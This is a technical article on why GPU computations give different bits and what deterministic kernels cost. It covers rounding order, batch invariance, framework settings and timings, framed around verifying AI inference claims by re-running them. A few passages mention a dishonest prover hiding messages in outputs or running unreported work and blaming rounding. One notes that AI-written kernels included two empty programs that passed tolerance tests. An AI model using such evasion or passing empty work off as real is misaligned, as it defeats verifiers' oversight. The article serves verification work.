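# Deterministic GPU kernels and their cost for verifiable re-execution

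## Why can the same GPU computation return different bits?

Verifiable re-execution checks a claim about a computation by running the computation again. A prover runs an AI model and reports the model, input and output. A verifier then repeats the run and compares the results, usually by comparing hashes, which are short strings that change unpredictably when any bit of the data changes. The claim is supported if the hashes match, and a mismatch counts against it. This check assumes that an honest repeat gives the same bits, but ordinary software does not guarantee that on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Deterministic kernels are GPU programs that do guarantee it, though they often run more slowly.

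*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial use in which an operator answers a request to a language model, publishes hashes of the request and the answer, and stakes money. Anyone may dispute the answer within a set period. If someone does, a committee of verifiers re-runs the request and each member votes on whether the bytes match. An operator who loses the vote loses the stake. If the hash covers the model's raw scores as well as its text, a single number that rounded differently is enough to make an honest operator appear to have cheated.

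*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) is aimed at verifying agreements between rival states to restrain AI development, where the prover owns the chips and the verifier does not trust the prover. Under such an agreement, the prover could record a hash of one array of numbers from late in the computation, since almost any earlier change would alter the hash. The verifier could instead accept small differences, but Cankaya argues that this would let a dishonest prover hide messages in the outputs, or run unreported work on the same chips and blame the mismatch on rounding.

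### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has eight significant binary digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 24. After each addition, the hardware normally rounds the exact sum to the nearest number the format can hold.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, or 1.0078125, so any sum between 1 and the midpoint of about 1.0039 rounds down to 1.

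- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which lies above the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Large number early: 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds to 1.

The two answers differ in their last bit because floating-point addition is not associative, meaning (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In FP32 both orders agree for these three numbers, but Yuan and colleagues also show that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives different bits in both formats. Extra digits make the differences smaller but don't remove them.

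NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) explains that any processor that follows the IEEE 754 arithmetic standard gets the same result when it performs the same additions in the same order. Explaining why the bits differ therefore means finding what changes the order.

### How a GPU divides a sum

A GPU contains many cores that work at once; the widely used NVIDIA H100 has 132. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation in parallel on those cores. Many kernels perform a reduction, which combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them.

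Language models perform many reductions. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the output is the sum of the products, often thousands of them, along a row of one matrix and a column of the other. Attention, which weighs earlier tokens (word fragments) while the model processes the current one, sums over the whole preceding text. Normalization layers average the squares of the numbers that represent a token. When several GPUs share each layer's matrices (tensor parallelism), a communication step called all-reduce adds up their partial results.

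The simplest approach is to compute each sum on a single core, which works well when there are more sums than cores. With only a few long sums, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel divides each long sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Engineers call this split-K in matrix multiplication and split-KV in attention. Splitting a sum regroups its additions, which can change the rounded result.

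The number of sums depends on how the model is served. Each request goes through two stages: prefill, which processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, and decode, which generates the answer one token at a time. Decoding a single request uses very little of the GPU's compute capacity, so serving engines run many requests together in a batch. With dynamic batching, they add new requests and remove finished ones between steps, so the size of the batch containing a given request can change from token to token.

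### Three causes of changed bits

An atomic addition is a hardware operation that lets many threads add to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but the order depends on factors such as cache contents, clock speed and heat. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports tests in which a split-K matrix multiplication with atomic additions ran 50 times on each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. On 15 of the 18, all 50 results were different. When the same split added its partial sums in a fixed order, it returned the same result every time.

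A kernel without atomic additions can still return different bits for the same request when the rest of the batch changes. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of GPU kernels written by AI agents, reproduces attention code that computes its number of splits from the batch size. For requests with long stored contexts, the formula gives 64 splits to a request that runs alone, 5 in a batch of 16 and 2 in a batch of 64. Each count groups the additions differently, which can change the bits. In the same split-K tests, five different split counts produced five distinct outputs on all six matrix shapes, even with the order of addition fixed.

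Widely used serving software has several such dependencies. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the split count and the width of work units in the attention kernel FlashAttention-3 both depend on the batch, and that the all-reduce algorithm depends on the number of bytes the batch sends. The division between prefill and decode also affects how additions are grouped. A request that prefills 100 tokens and decodes 50 more groups them differently from one that prefills all 150. This complicates verification, because a verifier already has the complete text and would like to process it in one pass.

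The remaining cause is a change of hardware or software. GPU generations differ in how their matrix units group additions, and a new library version may select different kernels. Alves and colleagues found identical hashes in all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but no matches between an A100 and an H100.

### Run-to-run determinism, position invariance and batch invariance

The weakest useful guarantee is run-to-run determinism, which means that the same inputs, in the same shapes, on the same hardware and software, give the same bits every time. The standard reduction in NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries provides this by default, adding values in a fixed tree order instead of using atomic additions. The guarantee holds only for the same GPU model and launch configuration (how the kernel divides its work among threads).

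Serving needs more than this, because a request may be in a different batch each time. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines two stronger properties. Let Fₙ be a kernel that processes an ordered batch X = (x₁, …, xₙ) of n requests, and let Fₙ(X)ᵢ be its output for the request in position i.

- The kernel is batch-invariant if xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ for all n, m, i and j. A request gets the same bits in any batch of any size, at any position.
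- The kernel is position-invariant if Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X) for every permutation matrix P, that is, for every reordering of the batch. A request gets the same bits wherever it sits, provided that the batch keeps its shape.

Batch invariance implies position invariance, but not the reverse. Both definitions assume run-to-run determinism, because they treat the kernel as a function with one output per input.

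Position invariance, read strictly, covers only the reordering of a fixed set of requests. To extend it to new neighbours in a batch of the same shape, Zhao and colleagues must also assume that the values in one request never enter the computation of another. Cankaya's experiments support this assumption. Changing the neighbours' tokens never changed the first request's bits, although changing the batch size often did.

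A kernel can be run-to-run deterministic without being batch-invariant, as in this example adapted from Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a GPU has two cores, each request is a row of four numbers to add, and one row is 1, 0.0016, 0.0016, 0.0027.

When the batch contains only that row, the kernel splits the row so that both cores have work. One core computes 1 + 0.0016, which rounds to 1 in BF16. The other computes 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding the two results gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078125.

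With four rows in the batch, the cores have enough work without splitting rows, so each core sums whole rows from left to right. The running total starts at 1 and each small number is too small to change it, so the answer is 1.

A thousand repeats with the row alone give 1.0078125 a thousand times, and a thousand repeats in a batch of four give 1 a thousand times. The kernel is run-to-run deterministic. It is also position-invariant, since every row in a batch of four goes through the same steps. But it is not batch-invariant. (Real matrix kernels usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to BF16 at the end, so the effect is less stark in practice.)

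Like this kernel, standard matrix multiplication is position-invariant but not batch-invariant in Zhao and colleagues' inventory. Attention without splitting has both properties, but attention with split-KV has neither, because the splits can depend on the mix of request lengths in the batch.

The property a verifier needs depends on what the prover recorded. If the verifier can replay the original batch, run-to-run determinism is enough. If it knows only the batch's shape at each step, it can fill the other places with padding and rely on position invariance. If it has only the request, it needs batch invariance. *DiFR* (2025) points out that batch invariance makes verification simple on fixed hardware and software, because the verifier can run the model once and test for exact equality.

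### Why "concurrency plus floating point" misses most of the variation

Atomic additions on a GPU can give different results from run to run because threads finish in an unpredictable order and floating-point addition depends on order. This is a common explanation for varying outputs, and Yuan and colleagues give a version of it in which thread scheduling determines the order of summation. But it rarely applies to the forward pass of a language model, the computation that turns input into output, because the forward pass rarely contains atomic additions.

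*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows with a short test that concurrency and rounding need not make results vary. The test multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Each multiplication involves plenty of both, yet all 1,000 products are equal. Cankaya later ran whole models on the unmodified inference libraries vLLM and Transformers, with no determinism settings. With hardware, software and batch size held fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except for a few models discussed below.

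Server load varies, so the same prompt might share a batch with three other requests at a quiet moment and with forty an hour later. The engine then receives different inputs and can produce different outputs, even though the user sent the same prompt both times. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers built on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

The company also generated 1,000 completions of one prompt with the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the highest-scoring token and so should produce the same text every time. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical. This result alone doesn't settle which explanation is right, because batch-invariant kernels also avoid atomic additions.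 Cankaya's repeats are better evidence because they kept the ordinary kernels and fixed only the conditions.

A difference in the last bits can change which word the model chooses when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the texts then diverge. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared requests run singly with the same requests under dynamic batching. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no tokens matched after it. Final answers can also change, as they did on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K when Xin and colleagues varied only the load on the serving engine SGLang.

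The common explanation does hold in some cases when serving models. Cankaya found run-to-run variation in some models whose weights had been compressed to integers, and traced it to kernels that use atomic additions. A different kernel for the same compressed format removed the variation. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) reports a similar problem with LoRA, a method that adapts a model by adding small matrices to it. Atomic split-K changed the generated text in 17.30% of comparisons on GSM8K. Adding in a fixed order stopped this at any given batch size, though changing the batch size could still alter the output. Training is a larger exception, because a common kernel for computing attention's gradients also uses atomic additions.

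### Measuring the cost

Publications report the slowdown from requiring repeatable bits in different units, including seconds, tokens per second, "times slower" and per cent. These figures can be compared using the time ratio r, which is the running time when bits must be repeatable divided by the running time without that requirement. For the same work and hardware, throughput falls to 1/r of its former value, a loss of 1 − 1/r. A ratio of 1.25 means 25% more time but a 20% loss of throughput, and the gap widens quickly as r grows. At r = 2, running time rises by 100% and throughput falls by 50%. At r = 10, running time rises by 900% and throughput falls by 90%.

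For example, in Thinking Machines Lab's own timings, one GPU running the small model Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 requests with vLLM's default settings and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, so r was about 2.1 and the loss was 53%. A better attention kernel cut the time to 42 seconds, which lowered r to about 1.6 and the loss to 38%. Ratios of latency, the time one user waits, need more care, because a lightly loaded server can take twice as long on each answer and still complete every request that arrives.

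## How can a GPU add numbers in a fixed order without atomic additions?

A GPU adds numbers in the same order every time if the kernel's design, rather than the timing of its threads, determines which numbers are added together at each step. Several methods do this, and they variously require memory for intermediate results, time spent waiting, or an extra pass over the data. The overhead is a few per cent or nothing for most operations, but high for those that write to unpredictable memory locations.

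### Adding 100 numbers

GPU threads run in groups called thread blocks. Threads in the same block run on one core, share a small fast memory, and can wait for each other at a barrier. Separate blocks normally have no such barrier within a running kernel, so the hard part of a large sum is combining the blocks' results.

With atomic additions, 100 threads can each load one number and add it to the same memory cell. This needs no extra memory and only a few lines of code. But *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is slow, because the cell can accept only one addition at a time. The program is therefore as slow as a serial sum but lacks its fixed order. A more practical version has five blocks add 20 numbers each and uses atomic additions only for the five partial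 sums, which can still arrive in 120 different orders.

The simplest fix is to store the five partial sums in separate cells and add them in a second pass. A GPU can run two kernels one after the other, so the second kernel starts only when all five partial sums are ready, then adds them from first to fifth. This requires five cells, a second kernel launch and time to read the partial sums back.

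A variant avoids the second launch by counting finished blocks. Each block writes its partial sum to its own cell and then adds one to a shared integer counter. The block that brings the counter to five is the last to finish, and it adds all the partial sums in their numbered order. The counter uses an atomic addition, but on integers, which add exactly in any order. The floating-point additions happen in the same order on every run, even if a different block finishes last.

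Within a block, the usual method is to add the numbers in a fixed tree. Suppose one block of 128 threads holds all 100 numbers, with zeros in the 28 spare places. In the first round, the block adds number 65 to number 1, number 66 to number 2, and so on, which leaves 64 values. The next round leaves 32, and after seven rounds one value remains. A single thread would need 99 additions in a row. However, the tree needs a barrier after every round, and more threads are idle each time. Its result may also differ in the last bits from that of a left-to-right sum, so a verifier has to use a tree of the same shape.

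A semaphore makes the blocks take turns. The first block adds its partial sum to the running total, then sets a flag that lets the second block add its own, and so on to the fifth. This avoids storing the partial sums and adding them in a second pass, but a block that finishes early has to wait for every block before it.

The remaining approach makes the order irrelevant. Numbers that share an exponent add much like integers, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, and integer addition doesn't round. If all 100 numbers were whole multiples of 1/1,024 and the format had enough digits for every possible subtotal, any order would give the same bits. Real inputs vary too much in size for that, so NVIDIA's Reproducible Floating-point Accumulator divides them among a fixed number of exponent ranges, called bins. Additions within a bin share one scale, so their order doesn't matter. The default is three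 bins. More bins make the total more accurate but require more intermediate sums. This method needs extra arithmetic for every input, while the other methods only change how the partial sums are combined.

### The cost for large sums

Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed several of these methods on NVIDIA's V100 and GH200 GPUs and AMD's MI250X. Each test computed 100 sums of 4,194,304 numbers in 64-bit floating point (FP64). The times are in milliseconds.

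| Method | Fixed order? | V100 | GH200 | MI250X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions only | No | 872.0 | 738.7 | not tested |
| Block sums, then atomic additions | No | 6.456 | 3.019 | 6.394 |
| Block sums, counter, tree in the last block | Yes | 6.469 | 3.254 | 6.552 |
| Block sums, final addition on the CPU | Yes | 6.491 | 3.226 | 6.275 |
| Vendor library (CUB or hipCUB) | Yes | 6.877 | 3.155 | 6.378 |

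Using only atomic additions took 135 times as long as the fastest method on the V100 and 245 times as long on the GH200. A fairer baseline is the method that uses atomic additions only to combine partial sums. Compared with that method, the best fixed-order method on each GPU took r = 1.002 times as long on the V100, 1.05 times as long on the GH200 and 0.98 times as long on the MI250X. The times are close because almost all the work is reading and adding four million numbers. On the V100, only 128 partial sums were left for the final step. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that there is "no reason" to use atomic additions for a plain sum.

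They also tested whether the differences caused by atomic additions are normally distributed, which would help a verifier that wanted to accept small differences. When atomic additions combined only the block sums, the differences approached a normal distribution, but its mean and spread depended on the data and the GPU. The differences were not normally distributed when atomic additions computed the entire sum. A tolerance based on one kernel could therefore be wrong for another.

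Small sums are less favourable to a fixed order, because launching a second kernel takes up a larger share of the time. This is one reason why CUB, NVIDIA's library of parallel building blocks, now offers a choice. NVIDIA describes three levels for its reductions:

- `not_guaranteed` uses atomic additions and can finish in a single kernel launch. It is typically the fastest level, particularly for small arrays.
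- `run_to_run`, the default, combines numbers first within each thread, then across groups of threads, then across the block. A second kernel adds the block sums. NVIDIA describes it as slightly slower than the first level.
- `gpu_to_gpu` uses the accumulator with exponent bins and gives the same bits on different GPUs. It increases running time by 20 to 30% for large inputs on an H200, which is a throughput loss of about 17 to 23% for that operation.

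The default level can't guarantee the same result across GPU generations because, as NVIDIA's *cub::DeviceReduce* explains, the library may divide the input into tiles of different sizes on different architectures, which changes the shape of the addition tree. The strictest level covers only reductions, so it doesn't make a whole language model's results portable. Matrix multiplications, for example, do most of their additions in other kernels.

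*TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman et al., 2026) provides a more recent measurement from a harder case. Its kernel computes gradients for a form of attention used in protein-folding models, where several sums run along different axes of the same data, so no division of the work keeps every sum within a single block. Each block writes its contributions to its own cells, and later kernels add them in ascending order. All four gradients were identical over five repeats in each of 600 test cases. On H100 GPUs, the fastest versions without a fixed order computed the gradients in 2.8–4.1% less time with an attention head size of 32 (r = 1.03–1.04) and 11.0–13.7% less time with a head size of 16 (r = 1.12–1.16).

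Memory can be the larger problem here. The kernel divides the input into tiles of 64 positions and stores each tile's contribution to one of the gradients separately in a buffer. With 768 positions, the buffer holds 12 contributions for each final number. The number of tiles grows in proportion to the input length and the gradient grows with its square, so doubling the length makes the buffer eight times larger. Semaphores would avoid this buffer, but blocks would have to wait for each other, as they do in the deterministic mode of the attention kernel FlashAttention-3.

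Ran and colleagues compute another of the gradients in stages to save memory. The kernel fills a small buffer, adds its contents to a running total in FP32, and reuses the buffer. Because the total stays in FP32 between stages and the order of additions stays the same, the buffer's size doesn't affect the bits of the result.

### Why most operations lose almost nothing

A neural network usually computes many sums at once. With 500 separate lists of 100 numbers, each core can add up whole lists, which fixes the order within each list without extra work. A large matrix multiplication can be divided the same way. An output of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, cut into tiles of 128 by 128, makes 256 tiles, more than enough to occupy the 132 cores of an H100.

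Thinking Machines Lab gives this as one of two reasons why avoiding atomic additions slows most neural network operations only negligibly. The other is that libraries have adopted the methods above for cases with too few sums to occupy the whole GPU.

Newly written kernels fit this account. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol write an optimized kernel for each of 100 operations in the benchmark KernelBench. They accepted a kernel if it compiled and matched a reference within a tolerance, so a kernel with atomic additions could pass. Only one of the 100 used a floating-point atomic addition. Two of the others were empty programs, which the tolerance tests had missed. The rest appeared run-to-run deterministic on inspection and in tests.

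Older evidence from the framework PyTorch supports the same conclusion. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the operations that its documentation lists as potentially nondeterministic, with 10,000 runs on an H100 and many different settings. Only nine operations gave varying results. Variation was more likely to appear with larger inputs, so a quick test on a small array can miss it.

### Scatter-add and index-add

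For some operations, the kernel can't assign each sum to a core in advance because the data determines which numbers belong together. Suppose each of the 100 numbers now has a label from 1 to 10, and the kernel has to compute a total for each label. This is a scatter-add. PyTorch's `index_add` does the same with whole rows, adding each input row to the output row given by its index. Graph neural networks rely on such operations. In a network of scientific papers linked by citations, for instance, each paper's representation includes a sum over the papers it is connected to, and the number of connections varies widely.

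Atomic additions work well when each number has a label and must be added to the output cell for that label. A hundred threads can add their numbers at once, and they conflict only when two numbers have the same label. Storing partial sums is less attractive here than before, because any block might receive any label, so each block would need its own copy of the entire output.

A kernel can fix the order by first sorting the numbers by label. The sort must keep numbers with equal labels in their original order, or the order of additions can still vary between executions. The kernel can then add the numbers in each run of equal labels, using an operation like CUB's `ReduceByKey`. This requires several passes over the data and space for a sorted copy. If one label is very common, its run can also take longer to add than the others, leaving other threads idle. Processing the additions one after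 another would also fix the order, but would leave most of the GPU unused.

A fixed order slows `index_add` much more than it slows a plain sum. On an H100, with an input of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and an output half that size, Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed `index_add` at 12.8 microseconds with atomic additions and 161 microseconds with a fixed order. The fixed order took 12.6 times as long, which is a 92% loss of throughput. They could not get a deterministic result for the related operation `scatter_reduce`. PyTorch's documentation indicated that one was available, but the program stopped with an error.

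The ratio is smaller in a complete model, since other operations take time too. The same study trained a small graph network on 2,708 publications and the citations between them. Ten passes over the data took 0.48 seconds with deterministic `index_add` and 0.18 seconds with the nondeterministic version, so r was about 2.7. Inference took 3.92 and 2.17 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.8. With the nondeterministic version, 1,000 training runs from the same starting point produced 1,000 different sets of weights, so comparing hashes of the final weights would have rejected every honest repeat. `index_add` was the only source of variation, and all the models reached similar losses.

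These figures come from 2024 software and a very small model, so the ratios may not carry over to current systems. They also reflect how GPUs schedule work, not only the difficulty of the task. In the same study, Groq's LPU, a chip whose every step is fixed before the program starts, ran the same `index_add` in a guaranteed order in 12.0 microseconds, about as fast as the H100 with atomic additions.

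A library function can fail to provide the determinism its documentation guarantees. *CUB 1.17.0*, the release notes for an older version of NVIDIA's CUB library, reports that performance optimizations had broken the run-to-run determinism of `ReduceByKey` and of another function that computes running totals. NVIDIA's current documentation again lists `ReduceByKey` as run-to-run deterministic. By contrast, AMD's *rocThrust bitwise reproducibility* states that the results of its equivalent function may vary by default with floating-point numbers, unless the programmer selects a slower deterministic policy.

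Language models mostly avoid this overhead. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the only common exception is the gradient of attention, which is computed only in training.

### A serving kernel that still used atomic additions

Serving has exceptions too, including the GPTQ models whose outputs varied between runs in Cankaya's experiments. GPTQ compresses a model's weights to integers of a few bits each, and vLLM has more than one kernel for multiplying by such weights. The older one, derived from a project called exllama, splits each long sum among several thread blocks, which add their partial results to the output with atomic additions. It does this when a layer has more than 128 inputs, as practically every layer of a language model does.

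With this kernel, the output probabilities of Qwen3-8B varied in both prefill and decode. The variation disappeared with a newer kernel, Marlin, and also with weights compressed by a different method, AWQ, so compressing the weights to integers was not itself the cause.

A second fault in the older kernel may have contributed to the variation Cankaya measured, because the experiments included a vLLM release from before the fault was repaired. In December 2025, Karatzas (2025), in *[ROCm][GPTQ][Bugfix] Fix GPTQ GEMM kernel output zeroing race condition*, reported that one block set the output to zero, but nothing made the other blocks wait for it. Some added their results too early, and the first block then erased them. The resulting errors reached 45 times the expected values, far more than rounding could explain. The repair sets the output to zero before the kernel starts, but it keeps the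 atomic additions, so their order is still unpredictable.

Replacing the kernel didn't require giving up speed. A log message in vLLM's *gptq marlin* gives "faster inference" as the reason to use Marlin, and the engine selects it for compatible models unless the user asks for the older kernel. The maintainers had planned to remove the exllama version but kept it because AMD GPUs still needed it. A prover and verifier who both use "vLLM with GPTQ weights" could therefore be running different kernels, and one of those kernels may produce different results when run again on the same input.

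Even with Marlin's fixed order, the same token and weights can produce sums that are rounded differently. *Route-Block Membership Selects Packed-AWQ Arithmetic* (2026) examines this in Marlin-style kernels for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks. The kernel processes tokens in groups of eight. Depending on its group, a token's sum may be computed whole or split and recombined, which can change the rounding.

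## What do the frameworks' deterministic modes switch on, and what do they cost?

A framework such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX usually selects a model's kernels from its own code and the chip makers' libraries. A deterministic mode limits this choice to kernels that add in a fixed order. The aim is run-to-run determinism, which suits training because the training program controls which examples go into each batch. These modes don't make the output for a served request independent of the other requests in its batch.

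### PyTorch's main switch

After a call to `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, PyTorch uses a deterministic version of an operation if it has one and otherwise raises an error. The documentation page *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the affected operations.

- PyTorch switches to another version for convolutions, `index_add`, `scatter_add`, sums and means in `scatter_reduce`, and the gradients of `gather` and `index_select`.
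- It raises an error for running totals of floating-point numbers (`cumsum`), weighted counts (`bincount`), products in `scatter_reduce`, and the gradients of several pooling layers and of bilinear image resizing, among others.

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) contradicts this list by using `index_add` as its example of an operation that raises an error. The example is probably out of date, because Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed a deterministic `index_add` on an H100.

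An error can help a prover by identifying an operation that a verifier might not be able to repeat. Setting `warn_only=True` replaces errors with warnings, and it also affects attention. PyTorch's faster attention kernels are fused, meaning that each does the whole calculation in one kernel. With `warn_only=True`, the fused kernels keep their nondeterministic gradients and PyTorch prints a single warning. With `warn_only=False`, two of them switch to deterministic gradients, and PyTorch disables the third, from NVIDIA's neural network library cuDNN, even when the program needs no gradients. Two people can therefore both report that they "enabled deterministic algorithms" when only one has a repeatable run.

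NVIDIA's training toolkit TAO has turned determinism on by default since version 7.0.1, according to NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility*. It uses `warn_only=True` and forces PyTorch's unfused attention, which is deterministic but slower. Bilinear resizing still produces only a warning, so NVIDIA does not guarantee bit-identical results for every model.

Convolutions have two settings of their own. cuDNN can offer several algorithms for the same convolution, and an optional benchmark times them and keeps the fastest. Small timing differences can change which algorithm is kept from one run to the next. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` fixes the choice, but the chosen algorithm may use atomic additions. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True` excludes such algorithms. The main switch also excludes them, but it doesn't turn off the benchmark.

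Compiled code can need a further setting. Earlier guidance for FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing variants of attention, recommended fixed shapes and the default compilation mode, but drisspg (2025) found that these make only the forward pass deterministic. Making the gradients deterministic also requires `torch._inductor.config.deterministic = True`.

### Why cuBLAS needs a fixed workspace

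NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is usually deterministic without any special setting. NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library* guarantees the same bits on every run with the same library version, on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores. Even cuBLAS's split-K kernels add their partial sums in a fixed order. But the guarantee doesn't cover programs with several active streams, which are queues of GPU work that can run at the same time.

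The problem comes from the workspace, which is scratch memory for intermediate results such as split-K's partial sums. When several streams share one connection to cuBLAS, the library divides workspace among the running multiplications, and this can change which kernel it picks. Suppose streams A and B each request a multiplication. If A has finished, B might get enough workspace for a kernel that splits each sum into eight parts. If A is still running, B might get less and use a kernel that doesn't split them. Each kernel gives the same bits every time, but B's result can vary between runs because the choice of kernel depends on timing.

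The environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` fixes the size and number of the buffers. According to Alliance Doc's *AI and Machine Learning*, its format gives the size in kilobytes and then the count, so `:4096:8` means eight buffers of 4 MB and `:16:8` means eight of 16 KB. NVIDIA warns that the smaller setting may reduce performance, while the larger one uses about 24 MiB of extra GPU memory, or about 0.03% of the memory on an 80 GB card. If PyTorch's main switch is on and the variable has neither value, the affected operations raise an error. Programmers can also avoid this nondeterminism by giving each stream its own workspace.

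Recent versions of cuBLAS have a second exception. They can emulate 64-bit arithmetic with 8-bit integers, which may need up to 8 GB of workspace. If cuBLAS can't get enough memory, it falls back to ordinary 64-bit kernels, so the amount of free memory can change the bits of the result. Supplying a large enough workspace in advance prevents this.

### TensorFlow and XLA

TensorFlow's equivalent switch is `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism()`. Operations with no deterministic version then raise an `UnimplementedError`, though the function's documentation warns that bugs may let some run without the error.

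This switch also controls the input pipeline, where it can slow training more than the deterministic kernels do. Suppose the pipeline crops each training image at random, using a generator whose next number depends on how many it has already produced. If several CPU threads share the generator, the crop for a given image depends on which thread draws a number first. TensorFlow therefore processes the images one at a time, which can make this step several orders of magnitude slower. The programmer can avoid most of the slowdown by using random functions that compute each number from an explicit seed.

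JAX programs run through XLA, a compiler that turns them into GPU kernels. OpenXLA, the project that develops XLA, distinguishes two causes of changed bits, atomic additions and autotuning. In autotuning, XLA times several kernels during compilation and keeps the fastest. A slightly warmer GPU can change which kernel is fastest, so two compiled versions of the same program can output different bits even if each version is run-to-run deterministic.

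Setting `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0` turns autotuning off but may result in a slower kernel. Alternatively, a user can autotune once, save the choices, and add `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss`, which stops compilation if a choice is missing. The second method looks better for verification because a prover could give the saved choices to the verifier, and both could keep the fast kernels.

`--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` makes XLA handle atomic additions with deterministic kernels, some of which sort the data first. Compilation fails if an operation has no deterministic kernel. The flag's effect on autotuning may depend on the version of XLA. Sergachev, who added the flag and made the older `--xla_gpu_deterministic_ops` include it, wanted to allow autotuning among deterministic kernels. But according to OpenXLA's current documentation, the newer flag also disables live autotuning.

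### Seeds and data order

A deterministic kernel repeats its output only if it gets the same input, and its inputs during training depend on random numbers. These numbers determine the initial weights, the order of the data and which values dropout sets to zero. A PyTorch program may need separate seeds for PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and each data-loading process. TensorFlow raises an error if one of its own random operations has no seed, but it can't detect a missing seed in Python or NumPy. XLA's flags don't control seeds or data order, so the program has to handle both.

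The same seed may not give the same random numbers on another GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), a study of how an auditor can repeat a training run, reports that five GPU models produced identical random integers from one seed for arrays of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 the oldest model's array differed from the others.

Fixing the seeds but not the kernels also leaves a lot of variation. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 several times with all seeds fixed but ordinary GPU kernels. On average, two of the resulting models disagreed on 14.68% of test images. With deterministic kernels and varied seeds, the figure was 14.89%.

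The order of the training data can change a model's predictions even when it makes no mathematical difference. Zhuang and colleagues trained small networks on a Google TPU, which is deterministic by design, and changed only the order of the images. In one test, every batch contained all 50,000 training images, so the gradient should have been the same in any order. The models still made different predictions because reordering the images changed the order of the additions.

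### Megatron and communication between GPUs

Megatron is NVIDIA's library for training large language models on many GPUs. Its `--deterministic-mode` option selects deterministic kernels and rejects some incompatible settings, such as a fused kernel for the loss. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this mode reuses saved choices for some autotuned kernels, or picks the least resource-intensive configuration if the software is too old to save them.

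Two environment variables usually accompany this option. Megatron can take its attention kernels from Transformer Engine, another NVIDIA library, which allows nondeterministic algorithms by default. Setting `NVTE_ALLOW_NONDETERMINISTIC_ALGO=0` allows only deterministic ones, according to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*. Setting `NCCL_ALGO=Ring` makes NCCL, the library that moves data between NVIDIA GPUs, use the ring method for all-reduce. Otherwise NCCL may choose among methods that add the GPUs' contributions in different orders.

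Sources disagree on whether the ring method is deterministic. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software Primus, describes it as deterministic. *Fix batch invariant mode* (wwwjn, 2026) replaced it with a tree method in the PyTorch training library torchtitan, on the grounds that the ring was not deterministic.

The two are probably describing different properties. In a ring, NCCL splits the data into chunks and starts each chunk's running sum at a different GPU. With four GPUs, one chunk might be summed in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. The values for a given element are added in the same order on every run as long as the data size stays the same. If the batch grows, the element can land in another chunk and be summed in a different order. So the ring can be run-to-run deterministic without being batch-invariant, and wwwjn's change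 was to a batch-invariant mode.

Even all these settings together can miss a kernel. AMD reports that neither Primus's deterministic mode nor Megatron's controls the kernels that Primus adds for the language model DeepSeek-V4. AMD trained an eight-layer version of the model twice on MI355X GPUs with both modes on and compared the losses. Two of the added kernels broke reproducibility, both in the gradient computation. AMD then measured a reproducible configuration with all the added kernels off and unfused attention. AMD describes this configuration as a way to check correctness rather than to train models, and it needs so much memory that it works only with short sequences.

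### A reproducible reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning combines serving and training. A language model generates answers, a program scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one token differs between runs, the next training step gets different data, so serving and training both have to be repeatable.

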